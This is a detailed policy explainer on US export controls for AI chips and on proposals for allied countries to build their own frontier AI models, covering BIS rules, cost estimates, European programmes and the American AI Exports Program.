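# US export controls on AI chips and allied countries' frontier AI projects

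## What the US controls and who can buy today

The United States restricts sales of AI chips, the processors built to train and run large AI models, to China and a number of other countries. Close allies such as France and Japan can buy the best chips from Nvidia, the dominant American designer, without US government approval. Should an ally keep that access if it announces that it will build, alone or with others, models as capable as the best American ones and keep them under its own control?

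### Why chips, and how the controls work

AI chips are easier for governments to control than software, research papers or engineers, all of which cross borders with little friction. The chips are physical goods, and training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes tens of thousands of them or more, linked in a cluster to work on a single run. Few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold outside China, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build. A government with legal authority over the designer and leverage over the manufacturer can therefore decide who assembles a large cluster, which is about as close as any government can come to deciding who trains a frontier model.

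The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the US export control system. It writes the Export Administration Regulations, decides on applications for export licences (permissions to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country) and keeps the Entity List of foreign companies and people to whom sales are restricted. Its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports from the United States, onward shipments between foreign countries and transfers inside a foreign country, as BIS explained in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Act also lets BIS change its rules without first publishing a proposal and taking comments, so an ally's legal position can change on the day a notice appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

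BIS first imposed its controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The control list does not work by product name. It sets a performance line, and any chip above the line falls under control whatever its brand. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

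Nvidia's H100, the main chip of its Hopper generation, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16). It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same at either precision. The B200, from the next generation, Blackwell, has a TPP of about 36,000. Since October 2023, the most tightly controlled class has started at 4,800 (lower for small, dense chips), so both chips are well above the threshold. Companies can still design chips that fall just below it. Nvidia did that for Chinese customers after the 2022 rule, and BIS changed the threshold in 2023 to cover those chips.

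A chip's performance determines whether it is controlled, but whether a particular sale needs a licence depends on several kinds of rules. Country-based rules depend on the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and a controlled chip bound for Saudi Arabia, which is in one of the groups of concern, needs a licence whether the buyer is Saudi or Swedish. Headquarters-based rules depend on who owns the buyer, so the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese even though Germany itself faces no restriction. End-use rules depend on what the chips will be used for, so even a German company in Germany may need a licence if that use is restricted.

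Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but US law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified American software or technology, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Every leading chip factory relies on American tools, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip, including those that foreign companies design. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope when it overhauled the controls in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

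Having jurisdiction over a chip shipment is different from requiring a licence for it, and the difference matters for allies. When TSMC ships an Nvidia chip to Marseille, the US government has authority over the shipment but currently chooses not to require a licence.

### What Chinese companies can buy

BIS reviews most applications to sell advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses unless the applicant can show why it should not. Under the January 2026 rule, it decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided they were on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. BIS's examples are Nvidia's H200 (a Hopper chip with faster memory than the H100) and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's B200 does not qualify because it is far over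 the limit.

Case-by-case review does not guarantee approval, and exporters must meet many conditions to get it. Some of these protect American customers. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any order from a US buyer or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve US buyers. The total processing power of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product. If American customers had received a million H200s, the limit for China and Macau would be 500,000.

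Other conditions concern who uses the chips:

- The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers.
- If the buyer will rent out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea. It must also verify that the buyer will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up a trained model) to users whom the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
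- An independent laboratory with American headquarters and no financial stake in the deal must test a sample from every shipment, on American soil, before the chips leave.

The exception covers only exports from the United States. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai still face a presumption of denial, as do chips for a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in China than for the same chips in Malaysia.

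By early 2026 exporters had begun to doubt whether the rule on Chinese companies abroad was still in force. BIS had introduced it in November 2023, and in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration folded it into the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into tiers. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS said that the older requirement still applied. A supplier needs a licence to sell advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. This applies wherever the company's office or data centre is located. BIS added that legitimate data-centre operators could keep using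 the chips they had until further notice.

As of June 2026, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* still required a licence to send the top class of chip to "any destination worldwide", including allies such as France and Japan. Licence exceptions eased this requirement on paper, and BIS was not enforcing it. For about eighteen months, the closest US allies' free access to these chips therefore depended on the government's announcement that it would not enforce the rule.

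### The rule of November 2026

Until that month, a Chinese company that could not buy chips could still rent them. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Johor or Jakarta could therefore lawfully buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese developer train models on them remotely.

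An interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is open to comment afterwards, changed this on 19 November 2026. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed its release. The original uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order changed the official term.

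The rule's main new feature is an end-use control on data centres. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is 12 million TPP. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips of early 2025, so the threshold equals about 760 such chips, or some 330 B200s, which is small compared with a frontier cluster.

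Several features make the control hard to evade. Morrison Foerster pointed out that the threshold covers linked data centres as well as single sites, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work among connected buildings. The control also applies after the sale. An operator that later takes on Chinese customers needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not exempt a seller either, although other export rules sometimes exempt foreign-made products with little American content. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that shops and social networks show their users. It reviews licence applications for other uses case by case.

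This is the part of the AI-chip controls most likely to constrain allies, because it binds a French operator in France. It targets the operator's Chinese customers, so a French company that trains its own model on its own cluster falls well outside it.

BIS also tightened the country-based rules by restoring the licence requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover national-security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes, and extending it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The stated reason for adding these five is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that a permitted buyer might pass chips, or access to them, to a forbidden one. Companies with American headquarters may still receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the exporter's side files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data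 centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

Days before the change, a scandal broke over Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. In *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, Ang (2026) reported allegations that Megaspeed had funnelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese firms through regional subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who inspected its subsidiary found unused server racks without processors, which suggested that nobody had ever installed them. Singapore responded to the new rule by defending its reputation and opening talks with American officials. Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres and said, "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment".

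The list includes Thailand, a US treaty ally, so an alliance does not by itself keep a country off it. BIS also gave the Secretary of Commerce power to add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. As written, that power concerns countries with a high risk of diversion, so it would be a poor fit for designating France merely because it was training a powerful model. A new rule under the 2018 Act, which the administration can issue without notice, would have a stronger legal basis.

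BIS also warned that it will watch for countries, including allies, that tolerate evasion. The consequences it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and "downgrading the country's status" in the export control system. It may also put foreign companies involved in evasion, including those from allied countries, on the Entity List.

Under the rule, chip factories must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to the top controlled class unless they have certain kinds of evidence to the contrary. BIS has now narrowed how designers in countries that face a licence requirement can supply that evidence, so a Singaporean designer will find it harder than a French one to get its processors made by TSMC.

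BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting the weights of some AI models. No other worldwide licensing scheme has replaced it, and a March 2026 draft of one was withdrawn.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to obtain the new licences. The text of the rule instead gives the 90 days to data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau before publication. Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 February 2027. An exporter with an unfilled order from Kuala Lumpur has needed a licence since 19 November, and the only relief Morrison Foerster identified for shipments is a conditional 30 days for goods already in transit. The public can comment until 19 January 2027,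 and BIS may amend the rule afterwards.

### Four buyers, 10,000 chips

Suppose four companies each want 10,000 Blackwell-class chips, or roughly 360 million TPP per company, for a data centre in their home country. None has a foreign parent, appears on the Entity List or works for a military.

| Headquarters | BIS country groups | Licence for 10,000 chips at home | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | A:1 to A:5, no D group | None | Can buy as soon as Nvidia can deliver |
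| Tokyo | A:1 to A:5, no D group | None | Can buy as soon as Nvidia can deliver |
| Singapore | A:6, no D group | Required since 19 November 2026 | Depends on BIS |
| Beijing | D:5, among others | Required | Presumption of denial |

BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* places close allies Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea in every country group from A:1 to A:5 and in none of the D groups. Most of these A groups track membership of international arrangements against the spread of weapons. None of the eight countries is among the five that BIS added in November, and the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement is gone. The Paris company therefore needs no licence, and no quota limits the size of its order. The seller has to check who owns the company and who will use the chips, but not what the company intends to train or how good the resulting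 model will be.

The Paris company needs a licence if it rents more than about 330 of its 10,000 chips to Chinese companies, because that crosses the 12 million TPP threshold.

Location could matter more for the Tokyo company. If it found cheaper land and electricity in Malaysia and wanted to build there, the chips would require a licence despite the company's Japanese ownership. An American cloud company building a data centre on the next plot would only need to ensure that the reports were filed.

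On 18 November 2026 the Singaporean company could buy on the same terms as the Japanese one, but the next day it no longer could. The new licence requirement depends on where the chips go, so the company could apparently still install the same chips in France without a licence, as long as they stayed there and served no large Chinese customer.

The Beijing company is unlikely to be able to buy Blackwell-class chips anywhere, because the headquarters-based rule also covers its purchases abroad. It could apply for H200s under the January rule, but it would need about 23,000 of them to match the processing power of 10,000 B200s, and its supplier would have to meet every condition on American supply, security and testing. It could also rent chips from a foreign data centre, which can serve it without a licence below 12 million TPP. That is equivalent to about 330 Blackwell-class chips, compared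 with the 10,000 it wanted.

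## Why allies might build a frontier model, and what it would take

The Paris company in the last example wanted 10,000 Blackwell-class chips. An allied frontier project, in which one or more US allies would build and control models that match the best American ones, would need about 300 times as many, according to the most detailed estimate so far. Nobody has started such a project, but several groups of researchers have argued that the middle powers should. Middle powers are countries with wealth and technology but no frontier developer of their own, such as Canada, Japan and the EU states.

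### The argument for owning a model

The argument for building a frontier model rests on two premises. The first is that the best models will bring economic and military advantages so large that a country without them falls permanently behind. The second is that a country renting those models from American companies could lose access whenever the US government decides. If both are true, the country needs its own model, almost regardless of the price. Anton Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents this case in *The Moonshot* and adds that critics, himself included, dispute the premises, not the logic.

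In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Leicht explained why a lead of a few months would matter so much. If an American firm's AI finds a better material, the firm can patent it, build the product, test it and feed the results into the next round of research while its European rival is still on the first round. The head start hardly matters if a new factory takes two years to open anyway, but it compounds more as design, testing and manufacturing get faster. Leicht conceded that the near term looks less alarming, since in an open market Europeans would also benefit from better American products, but he worries about Europe gradually losing relative power.

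The second premise was mostly theoretical until June 2026, when a US export control order led the American developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, concluded that a producing state can end access within days, regardless of alliances. They worry most about cyber defence, because the best models are increasingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. But they add that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, so the danger lies more in the future than in the present. They also think that only a handful of states can train models at the leaders' pace, so one can accept much of the allied case and still reject the project.

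*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a country builds its economy on foreign models, the supplier could copy its data, withhold the best capabilities or worsen the terms of trade, but that a country that limits its use of them to avoid these risks will lose ground in productivity, science and defence. Its writers come mostly from European and Canadian institutions and include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The paper presents a joint project as the only way to avoid both problems.

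### Leicht's $500 billion design

Leicht does not expect anyone to build what he describes, and he prefers deals that secure access to American models. He invites readers to take the essay either as a plan or as proof that the plan is absurd. His design is still useful because he estimates the cost of each part.

No single country could pay for the project or withstand American pressure, so he proposes starting with a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have a standing invitation, but he doubts they would reliably join because they depend so much on good relations with Washington. Members would hand over most of their contributions, in money and other resources, at the outset with no right to reclaim them. Otherwise, the United States could tempt a member away with data-centre investment or an exemption from export controls.

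The project would be a company much like an American AI lab, with a small group of founders and a great deal of freedom. Each government would appoint a senior official, or "project czar", to deal with the company. The company would absorb staff from developers such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, but it would not be built around either, because Leicht thinks top researchers no longer believe those firms can reach the frontier.

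| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips, and data centres to house them | $275–300 billion |
| Political support, such as electricity subsidies and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Temporary computing power until the new clusters are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents, for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
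| Sum of the items | $486–511 billion |

The sum matches his headline figure of about $500 billion over four years, though some of the items are rough. For example, he allots $10 billion to 150 senior researchers paid $5–8 million a year each, but four years of that pay comes to only $3–5 billion. An error of that size barely affects the total, which depends mainly on the chips.

Leicht estimates that the project would need 3 million or more Blackwell-class chips, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. He assumed it would need roughly as much computing power as one major American lab has scheduled, with less for serving customers and perhaps more for research, and did not base the estimate on a particular training run. He thinks the well-known figures of a few million dollars for training Chinese models are misleading because they cover only the final run and leave out the chips a lab needs for its experiments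 and for the AI agents that write much of its code. He says he is not a semiconductor expert and is confident only in the order of magnitude.

Leicht's figures imply a cost of $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including the data centre, and 1.7 to 2 kilowatts of power per chip. The cost estimate looks reasonable when roughly checked against a real purchase. Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a site near Paris (Laurent 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). If the loan covers the whole purchase, that is about $60,000 a chip. At that price, 3 million chips would cost $180 billion, which leaves $95–120 billion of Leicht's budget for the data centres and for the premium he expects an inexperienced buyer to pay in a tight market.

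Even with this funding, the project would at first depend on American companies. All its chips would be designed by them, and they would also supply the best coding agents, which Leicht expects to do most of the work at a leading lab by 2027. Until its own model could replace these agents, the project would have to buy access to them from the companies it was trying to catch. Leicht thinks it could deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if all went well.

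Leicht told 80,000 Hours that delaying a frontier project by six months would add at least $100 billion to its cost, because American labs would pull ahead and chips would become harder to get. Those six months have passed, so by his estimate the project would now cost at least $600 billion.

### What allies have now

The largest European programmes are far from 3 million chips.

| European site or programme | Chips | Share of 3 million | Status |
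|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, near Paris | 13,800 | 0.5% | Financed in March 2026 |
| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | 10,000 | 0.3% | Running |
| European Future AI Initiative | About 11,400, if running nonstop | 0.4% | Due to start in spring 2027 |
| Seven EU gigafactories | At least 700,000 | 23% | Open for bids since July 2026 |

The Deutsche Telekom figure comes from The Next Web's *GPUaaS is reinforcing the illusion of European AI sovereignty* (2026). The same article puts the 2026 AI infrastructure spending of Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $725 billion, so they are spending more in one year than Leicht's project would in four years.

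Mistral is the closest thing Europe has to a frontier developer, and it is growing fast. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion (La Clé Publique 2026, *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne*). It is also selling a gigawatt of computing capacity that it has not built yet, and the buyers include the chip-equipment maker ASML and the shipping group CMA CGM (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*). At Leicht's ratio of power to chips, a gigawatt would run 500,000 to 600,000 chips, but Mistral would have to share them with its customers. Microsoft alone has agreed to use part of Mistral's European infrastructure in a deal worth several billion dollars.

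The EU plans to build seven gigafactories, which are very large AI data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The European Commission is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors, McNeil (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. That budget looks small. Divided among 700,000 chips, €30 billion comes to about $49,000 each, which is half of Leicht's figure and less than Mistral borrowed per chip before paying for a building. At Leicht's prices, the money would buy about 340,000 to 370,000 chips. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, also found that only about €1 billion had been committed. Even if all seven sites open, a frontier project would still have to secure most of their capacity.

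South Korea has the most ambitious programme of any ally outside Europe. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. Up to 50,000 would go to the government's own programme, and most of the rest to companies such as Samsung and Naver. The whole supply is about 9% of Leicht's total, and it would be split among several owners with different purposes.

Since June 2026, governments have come close to starting a joint frontier lab once, with the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The Élysée, the French president's office, announced it on 2 December in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. Initial funding is over €1 billion and operations are due to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with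 private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have pledged €800 million over five years.

The lab will be non-profit and will study new kinds of AI system, such as models of the physical world. Le Fil IA (2026), an automated French news service, reported in *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* that EFAI will have 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. EFAI has roughly 0.2% of Leicht's figure for the budget and 0.4% of his figure for chips. With those resources, it can reach frontier parity only if it finds a method that needs far less computing power than today's. Leicht thinks such a method may exist, but he thinks an American lab with more chips would probably find it first.

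Other recent European plans aim at industry. In September, nineteen EU countries launched a programme of more than €10 billion to develop industrial AI, as Krempl (2026) reported in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*. In the same week as the EFAI launch, Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other groups promised joint AI projects, Euronews reported in *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). French president Emmanuel Macron told the audience in Paris that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

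### Smaller designs for a joint lab

Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone. They do not list members or set a target for chips. According to their figures, in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 H100s in the clusters catalogued by the research group Epoch AI, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. Leicht's 3 million Blackwell-class chips equal about 6.8 million H100s by the export rules' measure of processing power, more than 80 times the non-US G7 figure.

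They expect much lower costs than Leicht does. Extending past trends, they project that in 2028 the largest single training run will cost $6.6 billion and the largest cluster $20.6 billion. They point out that these figures are for one run and one cluster, and a leading lab may pay for several in a year. Most of the gap with Leicht's $275–300 billion exists because the estimates cover different things.

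Abecassis and colleagues also disagree with Leicht about method. They think a partnership could reach the frontier, or get near it, without matching American spending, by pooling chips across borders and betting on better algorithms. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close for less money. They also argue that a project that falls short would still leave behind trained researchers, data and infrastructure. Leicht thinks such a project would be pointless, because reaching the frontier was its only justification. If he is right about how much the frontier matters, these by-products would not make up for missing it, but the smaller project is the better choice if he has overrated its importance.

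In early 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, proposed a European AI institution in *Building CERN for AI*. The title refers to the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. EU countries and their close associates would found the institution with trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would work on making general-purpose AI trustworthy, and would eventually have the means to build the most advanced systems. CFG estimated the cost at €30–35 billion for the first three years. At Leicht's prices, that would buy roughly 340,000 to 440,000 chips if the institution spent all of it on chips.

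Under either plan, members would still depend on American suppliers. Abecassis and colleagues want to minimise the use of foreign-owned data centres, but they acknowledge in their notes that getting enough computing power requires American chips in practice, and that their plan assumes continued supply. CFG includes hardware research in the institution's mission, but it too measures computing power in Nvidia chips. If Washington blocked chip sales, both projects would stop, just as Leicht's would.

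### Staying a few months behind

A fast follower is a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. Mistral and several Chinese companies have tried this, with varying success. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, asked why allies should not offer Washington a fast follower's open model, free for anyone to download, that would beat Chinese open models without threatening the American lead.

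Leicht doubts that following the frontier labs would be cheap. A follower that does all its own research, only more slowly, spends nearly as much as a frontier lab and never has the best product to sell. One that copies the leading labs instead studies their models and trains its own on their answers, a technique called distillation. If the US government restricts those models, the follower loses its source just when its country most needs an alternative.

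He also doubts that the Americans would like it. If a follower released everything openly four months later, terrorists and hostile states would get every dangerous capability on a fixed schedule. American labs would have four months to earn money from each model before a free rival appeared.

*The Moonshot* mainly objects that an allied frontier model would serve little purpose. If the United States restricts access to its best models and those models are decisive, having a second-best model does not help. If the United States does not restrict access, importing its models is cheaper than building a worse one. Abecassis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on more economic grounds. They argue that followers lack the revenue that pays for the next generation of models, and that every company relying on a weaker model works less efficiently, though they accept that open models may be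 adequate for many commercial uses.

Leicht's dilemma is less clear-cut in practice, because access can be partly closed. A country might lose the best models for only a few weeks or for certain uses, and a domestic model six months out of date would keep its ministries and companies running. Leicht partly accepts this, since he would encourage followers as ordinary economic policy, for uses where the frontier matters little or the data is too sensitive to send abroad.

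How good a fallback it would be depends on the task. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which had said it would release the weights to everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, the top American models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models did so in six or seven. A harder test asked models to exploit known flaws in a browser component. The best American models achieved the most serious result in about 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The evaluators had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap. A country that wants AI to find flaws before its enemies do needs the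 same skills, so a follower would be a weak substitute for that purpose.

Woodward and Rogoyski favour a mix of cheaper protections: negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic hardware, keeping open models as a backup, pooling capacity within regions and investing in basic cyber security.

### Trading data centres for access

Leicht's preferred alternative is "compute-for-access", in which an ally helps an American lab build a large data centre quickly, and the lab promises in writing to offer its models in that country on the same terms as in the United States. The labs want this because they are short of computing power to serve customers and local opposition to data centres is growing in the United States. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a gigawatt within one to two years would be an attractive offer. He thinks American companies could pay for much of the construction,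 so the host would need far less than $500 billion.

He would sign with the lab rather than the US government, because the government can bring unrelated disputes into a deal. For example, Washington brought up food safety standards during talks with Britain on a technology agreement. A lab with a valuable data centre in Britain would have its own reason to lobby Washington against cutting the country off.

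None of the deals Leicht knew of contained such a promise. The United Arab Emirates had struggled to get permission to import the chips at all, so it was in no position to ask for more. Companies can also change their plans. OpenAI pulled back from its planned British project, citing energy prices and copyright, and partly withdrew from one in Norway.

Even a signed promise of parity with American customers would leave gaps. It would not help when American customers lose access too, as they did in June, and it would not cover models that a lab gives only to governments or a few selected companies. Leicht thinks allies would have to meet security standards set largely by Washington to get those models. Reed objected that in a real crisis the labs could not stop the US government from overriding their contracts. Leicht replied that the deal protects against a different risk, in which Washington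 allows general sale at home but not abroad. It would be hard to argue that a model is too dangerous for Japan if any American firm can buy it.

There is also an objection from inside the allied countries. Mistral has urged France to reserve cheap electricity for European AI companies (Chang 2026). It argued that if France sells the power to American firms, they can sell AI services back at far higher prices, and most of the profit will be made outside Europe. Mistral has an obvious interest in this, but power and suitable sites are limited, and those that go to American labs are not available for an allied project.

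Compute-for-access would still depend on American chips, but the chips would serve American companies, so Washington would have less reason to refuse them. Leicht said he would switch to the frontier project if there were both political will, which he does not see, and evidence that access deals were failing. They could fail, for instance, if the United States blocked them or restricted the supply of chips even to data centres of this kind.

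## The case for selling to allies without limits

Blocking chips for an allied project would reverse US policy, which since July 2025 has aimed to sell as much American AI abroad as possible, especially to allies. The officials and researchers behind this policy are mostly thinking of ordinary customers, such as ministries and cloud companies, and seldom discuss an ally that wants to match the best American models. Their arguments still support letting that ally buy chips like any other customer.

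### Reasons to leave allied buyers alone

Export controls exist to keep technology from adversaries, and France and Japan are not adversaries. The official purpose of BIS's November 2026 rule is to stop companies from "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips, so BIS objects to who trains the model. A French frontier model would help China mainly if someone stole or published its weights, or if the project passed on its chips, and the rules against supplying Chinese companies already apply in France. A control that stopped the French project would mostly protect American companies from a competitor.

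The White House also argues that sales abroad make the United States stronger. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), it proposed exporting the whole "stack", meaning every layer of an AI system from chips to finished applications, along with American technical standards. Sales pay for the next generation of products, and foreign developers build on American technology, which makes switching expensive. Laura Hiscott's *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), an AI Frontiers article that attacks the policy, quotes Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, as saying "Winning the AI race = market share". In *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, expects exports to bring jobs and influence and to make American AI "the global default".

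Supporters also warn that a country that cannot buy from America will buy elsewhere. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that unless American AI is as easy to buy as Huawei chips and DeepSeek models, "we will forfeit this technology race in large parts of the world". Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, compares AI with 5G mobile networks, where many countries bought Huawei equipment because, he says, the United States had no attractive package to offer. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a similar argument in January 2025 against the AI Diffusion Rule, whose middle tier had angered several allies. ITIF warned that countries forced to choose between the United States and China might pick whichever promised an uninterrupted supply.

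This argument is weaker for close allies than for the developing countries Sacks had in mind. Hiscott pointed out in December 2025 that Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips, and a French government that wants independence from Washington is unlikely to turn to Huawei for it. But refusing to sell to an ally could still damage trust in the United States among other countries. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai already describes the United States as moving towards a worldwide licensing system, in which a country may need White House approval to train its own frontier model, and blocking France would confirm that description.

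The last argument is that stronger allies make the United States stronger. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* that success against China is "far less likely" without help from friendly countries. The research firm Rhodium Group adds an economic reason in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. China's huge protected home market and enormous factories let its companies cut costs and pay for research, and no single Western market can offer the same advantages. Rhodium concludes that the West can keep its lead only by pooling allied demand and production.

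An allied frontier project would be a very large American export. The chips in Leicht's design would cost about $180 billion at the price Mistral paid. The project would also give democracies a second source of frontier models if the American ones failed or fell behind. Rhodium's argument supports the project less clearly, because an ally would be spending $500 billion to repeat American research. But the chip order would add to the demand that Rhodium wants the West to pool.

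### How the American AI Exports Program works

The government's main tool for promoting these sales is the American AI Exports Program. President Trump ordered its creation on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Under the order, companies form consortia that can offer a foreign buyer a "full-stack" package with five layers:

- chips, servers, data storage, networking and cloud services
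- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as education or healthcare.

In return, the consortia can get diplomatic support and federal financing through the Export-Import Bank and the US International Development Finance Corporation, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explained in *Promoting the Stack*. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, Kratsios announced further financing and a "national champions" initiative to connect leading AI companies in partner countries to the American stack, according to the Atlantic Council.

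The Commerce Department announced the first call for proposals in March 2026 in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*. William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said in the announcement that American leadership depends on "our ability to export our AI to allies around the world". The department took applications from April to June and received 78, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*.

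Officials disagreed about whether 78 applications was a good result. David Fogel of the Commerce Department said it was three times what the department had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Former Commerce officials had expected far more, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank. The number shows how many companies want to sell, but it is weak evidence of demand from governments.

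On 16 November 2026 the department selected 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, among them Microsoft and IBM, and selection brings government support but no export contract, the Free Press Journal reported in *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". Packages that buyers choose get priority in talks between governments, faster export licensing and priority referrals for federal loans, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. (The programme's name now has "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".)

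Salesforce's package, for example, would give a buyer the company's cloud service and data-management tools, along with AI agents that run on Salesforce's own models and on models from other developers. A tax office could use the package to answer letters, but it would be of little use to a government that wants to train a frontier model.

The benefits also differ by country. Faster licensing is valuable in Singapore or Brazil but worthless in France, where buyers need no licence. Where a licence is required, permission can be worth a lot. In November the Commerce Department agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*). In a rich allied country, the programme can mainly offer diplomacy and loans to companies that would probably sell there anyway. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports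 Program* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil urged the administration not to use the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue without it.

### American chips can run any model

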